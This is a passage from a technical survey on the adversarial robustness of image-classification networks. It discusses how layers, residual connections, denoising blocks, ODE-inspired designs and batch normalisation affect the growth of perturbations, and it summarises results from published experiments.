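By contrast, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that in a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the intermediate features of a misclassified image remain largely faithful to its true class. Attacks on one intermediate layer also had limited effect on classification from the others. This suggests that information about the true class survives well into the network and that the error arises in the last layers. But the intermediate features stayed faithful under attacks that targeted the final output. An attack on an intermediate layer can fool that layer, so where the damage appears depends partly on the target. Siddiqui and Breuel, however, found that in a standard ResNet-50 the features of adversarial images already differed statistically from those of clean images in the early blocks, and hardly overlapped with them by the fourth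 block.

### What a layer makes impossible to recover

Retraining experiments depend on how well the retraining goes. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, avoid this by asking how well any classifier could do with the features from a given set of early layers, f. Take two images u and v from different classes, and let the attacker perturb both until f gives them identical features. No later layer can then tell them apart, so the network must get at least one wrong. The smallest budget that allows such a collision is

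ε_f(u, v) = min over all ũ, ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ) of max( ‖u − ũ‖, ‖v − ṽ‖ ).

Without any layers, the two images themselves have to become identical. They meet halfway, at a cost of ½‖u − v‖.

Bhagoji and colleagues illustrate the effect of ReLU with the points u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). An attacker could make the two points identical by moving each a distance of 6.02 to their midpoint. With ReLU, the attacker can instead move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), which ReLU maps to the same point. Each of these moves has length 5, so the layer reduces the perturbation needed by about 17%.

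The lowest loss that any classifier could achieve on a network's features can be calculated from the collisions between many pairs of images. On two-class versions of MNIST, the first linear layer of a fully connected network, which reduces 784 inputs to 300 units, raised this minimum loss. The first ReLU raised it considerably further, and it was higher with narrower layers. The linear part of a CNN's first convolutional layer did not raise it.

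The convolution's perfect score shows a limit of the method. If a layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, two perturbed images can collide only if they are identical. The collision distance therefore stays at ½‖u − v‖ however badly the layer distorts the features. For example, if a layer divides the second of two coordinates by 1,000, the points (0, 0) and (0, 10) differ by only 0.01 in the features, but their collision distance is still 5 because a later layer could reverse the division. The intermediate layers of a CNN usually have many more values than the image, so the method attributes vulnerability only to layers that reduce the number of dimensions and cannot rank the others.

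Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, therefore add a random linear projection to fewer dimensions after the layer and look for collisions in its output. Suppose the projection in the example adds the two coordinates. The original points then have sums of 0 and 10, and the attacker has to move each point by 3.5 to make the sums equal. After the shrinking layer, the sums are 0 and 0.01, and moving the first coordinate of each point by 0.005 is enough, so the layer that looked perfect without the projection now looks very fragile.

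Wang and Cullina report that the extended measure gives non-trivial information about how well a layer's features support a robust classifier, even where the earlier distance gave none. It can therefore be used to trace vulnerability to layers that preserve information but make it easy to disturb, a third possibility besides early loss and late amplification. However, the next layer of a trained network is not a random projection, so it may rely on the fragile directions more or less than a random projection would.

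For layers that do shrink the grid, the type of pooling matters. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that larger feature maps help a network resist perturbations when followed by average pooling, but not when followed by max-pooling. They enlarged the maps by upsampling the input or changing the strides, which improved clean and robust accuracy in AlexNet, VGG and two ResNets.

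### Filtering the features

If perturbations grow inside the network, one remedy is to remove them there. Xie and colleagues noticed that adversarial images activate feature maps in regions with no relevant content, and added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152, one after each stage. Each block filters the features, passes the result through a 1×1 convolution and adds it to the block's input. The best filter was non-local means, which replaces the features xᵢ at position i with a weighted average over all positions:

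yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ.

The weight w is larger for positions with similar features, and C normalises the sum. This averaging tends to suppress isolated false activations and preserves patterns that recur across the image.

All the networks were adversarially trained on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 256-step pixel scale. Adding the blocks raised robust accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% against 10 PGD steps and from 39.2% to 42.6% against 2,000. Two controls tested whether this gain came only from the extra layers. One used "null" blocks, which have the 1×1 convolution but no filter, and the other used four ordinary residual blocks. Blocks with mean filters, median filters or bilateral filters (which average nearby positions with similar features) all did better than both controls. Removing the 1×1 convolution from the non-local blocks lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 36.8%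 against 100 steps, and without the shortcut around the filter the network did not train at all.

The benefit of the local filters was less clear against the five competition attacks, which had no access to the network. The network without blocks classified 43.1% of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 44.1% with null blocks and 43.6% to 44.4% with local filters. Accuracy rose to 46.4% with four non-local blocks and to 49.5% with one after every residual block.

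It is less certain that the blocks work by removing adversarial noise. They also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images, from 62.3% to 65.3%, about as much as they raised its robust accuracy. With standard training, they made no significant difference to clean accuracy. The blocks may instead help a network fit the difficult task of adversarial training. Xie and colleagues also found it hard to compare feature noise between networks, because adding a block changes the scale of all the features.

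The white-box tests were adaptive, because PGD computed its gradients through the denoising blocks, and 2,000 steps made the attack demanding. But each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies probably overstate robustness in the usual sense, where any error counts. The tests also predate AutoAttack.

### Computing all layers together

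Deep pursuit, proposed by Cazenavette and colleagues, changes how a network computes its features. It starts from the observation that a ReLU layer approximately solves a sparse coding problem in one step. The problem is to find a non-negative output w_j, mostly zeros, from which a matrix B_j can reconstruct the layer's input w_{j−1}. An earlier method, layered basis pursuit, solves this problem more accurately by running several iterations at each layer before moving on to the next. This makes each layer less sensitive to noise, but any remaining error passes to the next layer and accumulates with depth.

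Deep pursuit minimises the errors of all layers at once:

min over all w_j ≥ 0 of ½ Σⱼ ‖w_{j−1} − B_j w_j‖² + Σⱼ λ_j ‖w_j‖₁,

where w₀ is the image and λ_j controls how sparse layer j is. The computation has three steps:

1. An ordinary forward pass gives every layer a starting value.
2. Each layer in turn takes a gradient step and applies ReLU with a learned threshold. The gradient combines the layer's error in reconstructing the layer before it, B_jᵀ(B_j w_j − w_{j−1}), with feedback from the layer after it, w_j − B_{j+1} w_{j+1}.
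3. The network repeats step 2 a fixed number of times, and a linear classifier reads the last layer.

The feedback lets a later layer correct an earlier one, which a plain forward pass can't do. The same scheme can also include skip connections, which layered pursuit has no clear way to do.

On CIFAR-10, deep pursuit without skip connections needed more iterations than layered pursuit to become comparably robust, because information takes one iteration to cross each layer. With skip connections, deep pursuit did better than layered pursuit after very few iterations, and it also reconstructed each layer's input more accurately on average. However, the robustness comparison used the smallest network, with six convolutions, where little error can accumulate. It is therefore weak evidence that joint computation helps in deep networks, and the advantage over layered pursuit may come mainly from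 the skip connections.

Cazenavette and colleagues attacked these networks only with FGSM. A network that repeats its computation ten times is effectively much deeper, which may make a single-step attack even less reliable than usual. Without results from a gradient-free attack, or from PGD with gradients taken through all of the network's iterations, we cannot rule out that gradient masking accounts for some of the measured robustness.

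## Residual connections

A residual connection, or skip connection, adds the input of a group of layers to its output. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced it to make very deep networks trainable. In Kent's experiments, sensitivity rose with depth in plain CNNs but stayed nearly flat in ResNets. Residual connections change how gradients behave on average and how well a deep network trains, and either change could affect robustness. However, the connection alone does not put a tighter limit on how far a perturbation can grow.

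### The gain of a residual block

A residual block computes

x + F(x),

where the branch F usually consists of two or three convolutional layers. Its Jacobian is I + J_F, the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the branch. A small perturbation δ therefore leaves the block as approximately δ + J_F δ. The shortcut passes on an exact copy, and the branch adds its own response.

A branch with a gain of at most c can respond in the same direction as the copy, so the block's gain can reach 1 + c. For K blocks the bound is (1 + c)^K, which grows exponentially with depth however small c is, as Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023) note in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*. Ten blocks with a branch gain of 0.5 can enlarge a perturbation by up to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times. Ten plain layers with the same gain would shrink every perturbation to less than a thousandth of its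 size, so the shortcut raises the worst-case bound for a given layer gain.

Multiplying each branch by 1/10 lowers the bound to 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6. In general, dividing the branches by the number of blocks keeps the bound below e^c at any depth, or about 1.65 for c = 0.5. Each scaled branch can also cancel at most 5% of the perturbation carried by the skip connection, so after ten blocks the perturbation still has at least 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of its original size. The same scaling therefore limits how much the network can transform its input.

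A perturbation usually grows much less than in the worst case, because two random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the branch's response is perpendicular to the copy, the block enlarges the perturbation by a factor of √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, and ten unscaled blocks enlarge it about threefold instead of 58-fold.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* shows that simplified residual networks are equivalent to simplified plain networks with the same number of parameters but a different initialisation. For example, a single linear layer with a shortcut computes x + Wx = (I + W)x, which is a plain layer whose weights start near the identity matrix. Shortcuts therefore do not let these simplified networks compute anything new, and any difference in robustness must come from the initial weights and the training.

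### Gradients in random residual networks

Yang and Schoenholz (2017) calculated how gradients behave in residual networks with random weights in *Mean Field Residual Networks*. They used mean field theory, which treats layers as so wide that the input to each unit, a sum of many random terms, is approximately Gaussian. The calculation then only has to follow a few averages from layer to layer. The networks they studied are fully connected and have no batch normalisation.

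| Random network | Mean squared gradient as depth L grows |
|---|---|
| Plain, tanh | vanishes or explodes exponentially, unless the initialisation is balanced |
| Residual, tanh | grows like exp(c√L) |
| Residual, ReLU raised to a power below 1 | grows polynomially |
| Residual, ReLU | grows exponentially |

With tanh, quadrupling the depth only doubles the exponent of the gradient's growth. Each branch adds to the signal, so later units lie further out on the flat parts of the tanh curve and pass back less gradient. An active ReLU unit has a slope of 1 however large its input is, so every block multiplies the squared gradient by the same factor. Gradients do not vanish in any of these residual networks, but they do grow exponentially with ReLU, the activation in most ResNets, contrary to the usual claim that shortcuts also prevent such growth.

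How much this matters depends on the gain of the branches. If a ReLU branch typically returns a perturbation as large as the one it receives (a gain of 1), the gradient norm doubles every two blocks and grows 32-fold over ten. With a typical gain of 0.07, the norm grows by only 28% over 100 blocks. Yang and Schoenholz found that the best initial weight variance for a residual network depends on its depth, so no fixed rule such as He initialisation can be optimal for every depth. Dividing the branches by √K is enough to keep typical growth bounded, whereas the worst-case bound requires dividing them by K.

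Shortcuts also slow the loss of similarity between inputs. In random plain networks, the angle between the signals of two inputs approaches a fixed value exponentially fast. Yang and Schoenholz proved that it does so only polynomially in residual networks with tanh or powers of ReLU. A similar calculation applies to gradients. The shortcut carries the gradient back whichever ReLU gates are open, and only the part that passes through the branches becomes less correlated. For two inputs at right angles, ten blocks with a typical branch gain of 0.07 leave a gradient correlation of about 0.98, compared with 0.03 after ten plain layers. This fits Balduzzi's finding that skip connections greatly reduce gradient shattering. Comparisons based on FGSM may therefore understate any robustness advantage of residual networks.

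### A mean-field theory of adversarial training

*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) extends this kind of analysis to adversarial training. It shows why adversarial training can fail in a deep, narrow plain network, even when that network trains well on unmodified images, and why shortcuts prevent the failure.

In the model, a fixed random matrix turns an input with d values into a signal of width N. The signal passes through L trainable fully connected layers, and another fixed random matrix turns the result into K scores. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ²/N. The model's residual version has an extra fixed random matrix in each branch, which simplifies the calculation. The theory covers any activation with one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones, but the formulas here are for ReLU.

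The adversarial loss is the largest change in the scores that a perturbation η within the budget can cause:

L_adv = max over ‖η‖_p ≤ ε of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖_q.

Training minimises the sum of L_adv and the ordinary loss. L_adv does not depend on the true class, unlike the loss of Mądry and colleagues, so it resembles the extra term in TRADES.

The first result describes the network's Jacobian at a given input. In the limit of infinite width, its entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance ω^L/d, where

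ω = σ²/2 for plain networks and ω = 1 + σ²/2 for residual ones.

The plain factor is the same as in the recursion for input gradients. The residual one has an additional 1 because the shortcut carries the whole perturbation past each branch. The resulting bound on the adversarial loss is

L_adv ≤ ε · β · ω^(L/2).

The constant β depends on the two norms. For an l-infinity attacker and the largest change in any single score, it is √(2d/π), or about 22 on MNIST. For l2 changes in both the input and the scores, it is 1 + √(K/d), or about 1.1. Depth enters only through the last factor, shown here for ten layers:

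| Network | σ² = 2 | σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.000000000003 |
| Residual | 32 | 1.03 |

With equal weights, the residual network always has the larger bound. But with σ² = 0.01, the plain network passes on almost no signal, while the residual network still works. Kumano and colleagues therefore used σ² = 2 for their plain networks and 0.01 or 0.1 for their residual ones.

The bound is exponentially tighter than the product of spectral norms, by a factor of 2√2 per layer in a plain ReLU network. In numerical tests on untrained three-layer networks with a width of 40,000, the measured values came close to the bound. The derivation uses the Jacobian at a fixed input, so the result is most reliable for perturbations too small to change which ReLUs are active. For these perturbations, the bound becomes an equality for several pairs of norms. During training on MNIST, the gap between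 the predicted and measured losses grew for most pairs.

### Why deep, narrow plain networks fail to train

To follow training, Kumano and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with its upper bound. The bound depends on the weights only through the sum of their squares, so minimising it makes all the weights smaller, much like weight decay. For a plain network that starts from He initialisation (σ² = 2), the variance after training time t is

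σ²(t) = (1 − εβt/(2N)) σ²(0).

The weights shrink faster when ε is large and more slowly when the layers are wide.

A plain network can tolerate only a small amount of shrinkage. The squared gradient changes by a factor of (σ²/2)^L on its way back through L layers, and He initialisation keeps this factor at 1. Suppose training still works as long as the squared gradient shrinks no more than 10,000-fold. The weight variance may then fall by 84% in a 5-layer network, by 37% in a 20-layer one and by only 21% with 40 layers. In general, if m is the smallest workable factor, the network becomes untrainable after a time of

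2(1 − m^(1/L)) N / (εβ).

In deep networks, the time available is roughly proportional to N/(εL), so doubling the depth L halves it and doubling the width N restores it. Careful initialisation doesn't solve the problem, because adversarial training moves the weights away from the right scale.

In a residual network, the corresponding factor is (1 + σ²/2)^L, which is never below 1. If the weights shrink to zero, the branches disappear and the shortcuts still carry the gradient back unchanged. The only danger is exploding gradients, which smaller weights make less likely. Kumano and colleagues prove that a residual network that starts in the trainable range stays there during the period covered by the theory. They also prove that a network whose initial weights are too large eventually enters this range, but they could not test this second result in practice.

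The experiments on MNIST agree with the general pattern. Under adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, a plain 20-layer network could not fit the training data at width 256 but could at width 512. Residual networks did not have this difficulty under adversarial training, and standard training reached high accuracy at every depth and width tested. The theory doesn't predict the exact boundary between trainable and untrainable plain networks.

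The theory also depends on strong assumptions. The weights must remain independent and Gaussian, which is plausible only early in training, and the ordinary loss must leave their variance unchanged on average. In a real network, the ordinary loss could enlarge the weights again, which would keep the scores apart, and normalisation could also counteract the shrinkage. Adversarial training can work for plain CNNs of moderate depth. The VGG network of Bakiskan and colleagues, which has 13 convolutional layers, reached a robust accuracy of 42.5%.

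### Network capacity during adversarial training

Kumano and colleagues argue that adversarial training also reduces a network's capacity, its ability to represent complicated functions. They measure capacity by the Fisher–Rao norm, wᵀFw, where w is the list of all weights and F is built from the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. For a plain network without biases that starts from He initialisation, the expected norm is

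LK · (1 − εβLt/(2N)).

Without the constants, this is L − tL²/N. Extra layers increase the initial capacity in proportion to L but speed up its loss in proportion to L². To limit the relative loss as networks grow, Kumano and colleagues recommend keeping L²/N constant. A network with twice as many layers would then need four times the width.

The formula applies to plain networks, and Kumano and colleagues derive a separate one for residual networks. Capacity also declines in residual networks, but depth can matter much less. With 20 layers and σ² = 0.01, the relative rate of decline is about 1.1 times εβ/(2N), compared with 20 times for the plain network. The residual network also starts with a much smaller norm because its branches are weak.

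This norm probably does not measure capacity in a useful sense. In the plain model it equals L times the expected sum of the squared scores, so it falls whenever adversarial training makes the scores smaller, even though smaller scores alone do not change any predictions.

### Trainable networks that are not robust

The theory explains when a network can fit its training data, which is necessary for adversarial training to work but does not make the network robust. At initialisation, shortcuts do not improve the ratio of score to gradient, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary. The entries of the Jacobian are independent Gaussians with or without shortcuts, so the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction and the estimated distance is ‖x‖/√d at any depth.

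Kumano and colleagues also calculate the chance that a single gradient step with a small l-infinity budget flips the prediction of a random network with one output. Without biases, the formula does not include depth or ω. For inputs with 3,072 values of typical size 1, a step with a budget of 0.03 succeeds about 82% of the time, with or without shortcuts.

The robustness of the trained residual networks varied greatly, mainly with width. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, after 200 epochs of adversarial training. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

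| Width | MNIST, 5 layers | MNIST, 20 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 5 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| 250 | 45.8% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 34.0% |
| 500 | 79.2% | 73.4% | 51.7% | 50.8% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 87.9% | 67.9% | 66.8% |

At width 125, no network did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, although such networks are trainable according to the theory. Quadrupling the depth had little effect at most widths, but doubling the width always helped. With the same number of parameters, a network with 5 layers of width 250 reached 45.8% accuracy on MNIST, while one with 20 layers of width 125 reached 8.7%.

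These networks have no convolutions, and the benefit of width may not carry over to image networks in general. Kumano and colleagues mention earlier experiments with wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 in which extra width made the networks less stable under perturbation and did not necessarily improve robustness.

### Residual blocks as steps of a differential equation

Another line of work limits the growth of perturbations by choosing the branches carefully. It starts from a similarity between residual networks and numerical methods for differential equations. An equation dz/dt = f(z) describes how a point z moves over time, and the simplest way to solve it, the forward Euler method, takes a series of short straight steps:

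z_new = z + h · f(z).

In a residual block with the branch h · f, the step size h controls how far the block moves its input. An ordinary ResNet has h = 1.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust ResNet*, proposed using a smaller step size h. They argue that this limits how much noise can grow through the network, and they found improved robustness in experiments. *Dynamical System Inspired Adaptive Time Stepping Controller for Residual Network Families* (2019) relates a ResNet's sensitivity to its depth, the spectral norms of its weights and its step sizes, but points out that very small steps hamper learning because the network hardly transforms the data. A small h also doesn't guarantee robustness by itself, because training can make the weights larger and cancel its effect, so the design has to limit h and the weights together.

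Sherry and colleagues do this with the block

x − h Aᵀσ(Ax + b),

where A is a convolution or another linear operation, Aᵀ is its transpose, b is a bias and σ is ReLU or a similar activation. The branch uses the same weights twice, with a minus sign. The corresponding differential equation moves every point downhill on a convex, bowl-shaped function, and such a movement never drives two points apart. An Euler step has the same property if it is short enough.

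The condition on the step size follows from comparing two inputs, u and v. The bias cancels in the difference Au − Av. The activation then multiplies each entry of this difference by a number between 0 and 1, because ReLU neither reverses nor enlarges a change. If these numbers form the diagonal matrix D, the outputs of the block differ by

(I − h AᵀDA)(u − v).

The matrix AᵀDA is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm of A. The eigenvalues of I − h AᵀDA therefore lie between 1 − h‖A‖² and 1. The block cannot enlarge any difference as long as none of them is below −1, which requires

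h‖A‖² ≤ 2.

A block that meets this condition is non-expansive, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A stack of such blocks is also non-expansive, however deep it is.

With a single positive input, A = 1 and no bias, the block turns x into (1 − h)x. A step of 0.5 halves every difference between inputs, while a step of 3 overshoots and doubles it. If the minus sign were a plus, a step of 0.5 would multiply differences by 1.5, and ten such blocks would reach the full factor of 58. The guarantee therefore comes from the sign, the shared weights and the step size together, not from the shortcut alone.

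Sherry and colleagues estimate ‖A‖ with the power method during training. When a block violates the condition, they split it into several shorter steps that use the same weights. The network can thus become deeper without adding parameters or increasing its worst-case gain. Unlike some other designs with bounded gain, the method does not require orthogonal convolutions.

They compared this network with a similar unconstrained ResNet on CIFAR-10. The attack was 100-step PGD with various l2 budgets, and the last column shows robust accuracy averaged across them.

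| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, standard training | 90.2% | 14.2% |
| Non-expansive network, standard training | 84.2% | 23.4% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 90.1% | 30.4% |

The non-expansive design made the network considerably more robust without adversarial training, but it lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. Part of this drop may come from the network's smaller size, about 255,000 parameters compared with 497,000. The adversarially trained ResNet had higher clean and robust accuracy, though its training took roughly eight times as much computation. Sherry and colleagues tested only with PGD, so a stronger set of attacks might lower all three robust accuracies. The guarantee covers only the residual blocks, and extending it to the whole classifier requires bounds on the other layers and a large enough margin.

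Some researchers have gone further and replaced the fixed steps with a numerical solver that adjusts its step size, producing a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) attributes the vulnerability of ResNets to their step size of 1 and reports that neural ODEs are more robust. This advantage may not be real, however. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) found that the robust accuracy of neural ODEs under PGD was well above zero with an adaptive solver but 0% with two fixed-step solvers. The paper attributes the difference to gradient masking by the adaptive steps.

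Both fixed-step solvers used h = 1, so their failure could also fit the claim that large steps cause the problem. But one was a fourth-order method, which normally follows the exact solution much more closely than Euler steps do. If closeness to a continuous equation made networks robust, this solver should have shown some benefit.

### Comparisons of plain and residual networks

The experiment by Cazenavette and colleagues remains the best matched, because its chain and residual networks differ only in their shortcuts. The residual networks did better at sufficient depth, where the chain networks struggled to train, so the shortcuts may help mainly by making deep networks trainable.

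Cazenavette and colleagues offer a different explanation, which treats a network as a sparse coding problem. The solution to such a problem is more stable under noise if the columns of its matrix are nearly perpendicular. The largest cosine between any two columns is called the mutual coherence. When the weights of all layers are combined into one large matrix, skip connections fill in additional blocks and lower the smallest coherence that the architecture allows. Training need not come close to this minimum, however, so the argument shows only that a more stable network is possible.

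Other comparisons involve architectures that differ in many ways. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compares networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Those with residual connections were more robust than chain-like networks based on VGG, even when the VGG model had orders of magnitude more parameters. This makes parameter count an unlikely explanation, but the paper does not establish what role the shortcuts played.

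Cheng and Hu drew the opposite conclusion from their tests with random pixel changes. After 200 changes to the pixels of the digit itself, VGG-19 classified 74.8% of MNIST images correctly and ResNet-50 only 44.7%. When the changes could fall anywhere in the image, the figures were 36.3% and 30.2%. Cheng and Hu suspect that the shortcuts make ResNet-50 more vulnerable, but the two networks also differ in depth, width and pooling, and random noise is a poor substitute for an adversarial attack. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) stress in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* that even the internal design of the residual block can affect robustness.

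### Skip connections and transferable attacks

Shortcuts can also help an attacker who has no access to the target network. Such an attacker can compute a perturbation on a different network, the surrogate, and hope that it is transferable, meaning that it also fools the target. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Skip Connections Matter* that networks with skip connections make particularly good surrogates if the attack favours the gradient that flows through these shortcuts.

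The gradient of a residual network is a product with one factor of the form (1 + branch derivative) per block. For two blocks with branch derivatives a and b, multiplying out gives

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab.

Each term in the sum 1 + a + b + ab, where a and b are the derivatives of two residual branches, corresponds to a path back through the network. The 1 corresponds to the path through shortcuts only, and ab to the path through both branches. The Skip Gradient Method multiplies every branch derivative by a number γ below 1, which changes the sum to 1 + γa + γb + γ²ab. With γ = 0.5, a path through ten branches keeps about a thousandth of its weight. The attack takes ordinary PGD steps with this altered gradient.

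Wu and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network with perturbations generated on eight surrogate networks, using ten steps and an l-infinity budget of 16/255. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that all the surrogates classified correctly. The table shows how often the perturbations fooled Inception v3.

| Surrogate | Ordinary PGD | With γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
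| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

The altered gradient helped with every surrogate, by more than 13 points for all but ResNet-18. Among surrogates built from similar blocks, those with more skip connections generally produced more transferable perturbations. Wu and colleagues regard this as a security weakness of skip connections and question using them to build ever deeper networks. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extends the method to a broader class of shortcuts.

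The finding is compatible with evidence that residual networks can be more robust than plain ones. The table reports how often the target fails, and the target, Inception v3, has no residual connections. A network can be a good surrogate without being easy to fool itself. The comparison also includes no plain surrogates, and networks with more shortcuts are deeper, so the effect of the shortcuts cannot be separated from that of depth. The effect of γ is clearer because both attacks use the same surrogate. It may arise because the branches respond to details peculiar to one network, while the shortcuts preserve simple features that many networks share.

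## Normalisation layers

Most ResNets combine skip connections with batch normalisation, which rescales the signal inside the network. Kent's plain CNNs also use it, so normalisation may cause part of the rise in their sensitivity with depth. Theory supports this for networks with random weights, in which batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth if the network is plain, but much more slowly if it is residual. After standard training, however, normalised networks are usually easier to fool than unnormalised ones of the same depth, but the gap does not clearly widen with depth.

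### Batch normalisation in training and at test time

During training, a network processes images in batches, often of about a hundred. For each channel, a batch normalisation layer calculates the mean μ and variance σ² over the batch and replaces every value h with

γ(h − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β.

The scale γ and the shift β are learned, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. At test time the layer uses a fixed mean and variance for each channel, usually running averages stored during training. It then multiplies any change in a channel by

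γ/√(σ² + c),

which is large if the stored variance is small.

For example, two channels with γ = 1 and stored standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 have gains of 0.5 and 10. A perturbation that changes each channel by 0.05 before normalisation therefore changes them by 0.025 and 0.5 afterwards. Within each channel, its size relative to the signal stays the same. Across both channels together, it grows from 3.5% of the signal's spread to 35%, because the weak channel now has the same spread as the strong one.

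*Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2018) shows that random networks have the same problem. Each channel responds to a random direction of the incoming signal. Normalisation shrinks the directions in which images differ a lot and enlarges those in which they differ little, so noise spread evenly over all directions grows relative to the signal. In a trained network, a small γ can offset a small variance, so a weak channel need not have a large gain.

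### Gradient growth in plain networks

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, calculated how fast gradients grow in very wide, fully connected networks with random weights. With ReLU and large batches, each layer multiplies the squared gradient norm by

π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467.

The norm itself grows by 21% per layer, so it is 6.8 times larger after ten layers and about 310 times larger after thirty. Growth is faster with smaller batches. The formula gives a factor of 1.52 for batches of 32 and 1.79 for batches of 8.

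The factor for large batches comes from the way batch normalisation rescales the signal. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the signals of different images have a common part. In the deep layers of these random networks, this part accounts for 1/π, or 32%, of the signal's mean square. Batch normalisation subtracts it and scales up the remaining 68% until the variance is 1 again. The subtraction removes almost none of a perturbation to a single image, but the rescaling multiplies the perturbation's squared size by 1/0.68 ≈ 1.47.

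Without normalisation, He initialisation keeps the corresponding factor at 1. With normalisation, no choice of weight variance helps, because doubling a layer's weights also doubles the standard deviation by which the normalisation step divides. Larger initial weights scaled up the signal and the gradient together, but here the signal keeps its size while the gradient grows, so the estimated distance to a decision boundary should shrink by about 17% per layer.

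Kent's untrained CNNs fit this prediction well. Between 8 and 32 layers, their susceptibility ratio grew by 16 to 21% per layer. After training, it grew much more slowly, so the theory of random networks does not explain the sensitivity of trained ones. Yang and colleagues also found that the gradients inside their networks became much more even after a single training step, mainly because the weights grew. But larger weights alone do not change the output of a normalised network, so more even gradients do not necessarily make it less sensitive to its input. On MNIST, networks deeper than about 50 layers did not train at any batch size.

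These results describe typical growth, but worst-case growth can be much faster. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved that a normalised network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even with linear activations and orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances. In their experiments, the distance between specially constructed pairs of inputs grew exponentially with depth, while the distance between random nearby pairs hardly depended on it. The theorem applies to networks that take a whole batch as input and recalculate the normalisation statistics for each batch, so it does not directly cover networks that use stored statistics.

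Soleymani and colleagues attribute the growth to perturbations that add new directions to an input that spans only a few. To test this, they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and classified the noisy images with a normalised ResNet-56. Noise that changed only the strength of an image's existing patterns harmed classification much less than pixel noise of equal energy. This result fits their explanation loosely, because the experiment tested patterns within one image, while the theorem concerns patterns across a batch.

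### How skip connections change the growth

In a normalised residual network, each branch adds an output of roughly constant variance to the signal on the skip connection. After l blocks, that signal has a variance of about l, so the next branch contributes only about 1/(l + 1) of the total variance. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) found that normalisation shrinks the branches relative to the skip connection by a factor of the order of the square root of the depth. Each block therefore starts out close to the identity function.

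Labatie proved that noise then grows relative to the signal like a power of the depth instead of exponentially. If every branch has two layers and each layer alone would enlarge the relative noise by 21%, block l enlarges it by approximately

√(1 + 1.15/(l + 1)).

Over 50 blocks, or 100 layers, this comes to a factor of about 6. A plain network with the same growth per layer would reach about 200 million.

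This slow growth depends on having both skip connections and batch normalisation. Yang and Schoenholz showed that gradients grow exponentially in ReLU networks with skip connections but no normalisation. Gradients also grow exponentially in plain networks with batch normalisation. The combination may explain why the sensitivity of Kent's ResNets hardly changed between 18 and 152 layers.

### Robustness with and without batch normalisation

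Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained the same architectures with and without batch normalisation, then attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. The l-infinity budgets were equivalent to about 4/255 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6/255 on ImageNet. On SVHN, batch normalisation raised the clean accuracy of an eight-layer VGG network from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered its robust accuracy from 27.1% to 10%.

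The paper also compares VGG networks of different depths. The table shows robust accuracy. On ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the true class has one of the five highest scores.

| Layers | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with | ImageNet, without | ImageNet, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.6% | 40.6% | – | – |
| 11 | 53.7% | 43.8% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| 13 | 40.3% | 28.5% | 29.2% | 20.6% |
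| 16 | did not train | 28.9% | 32.8% | 22.0% |
| 19 | did not train | 30.0% | 34.2% | 24.5% |

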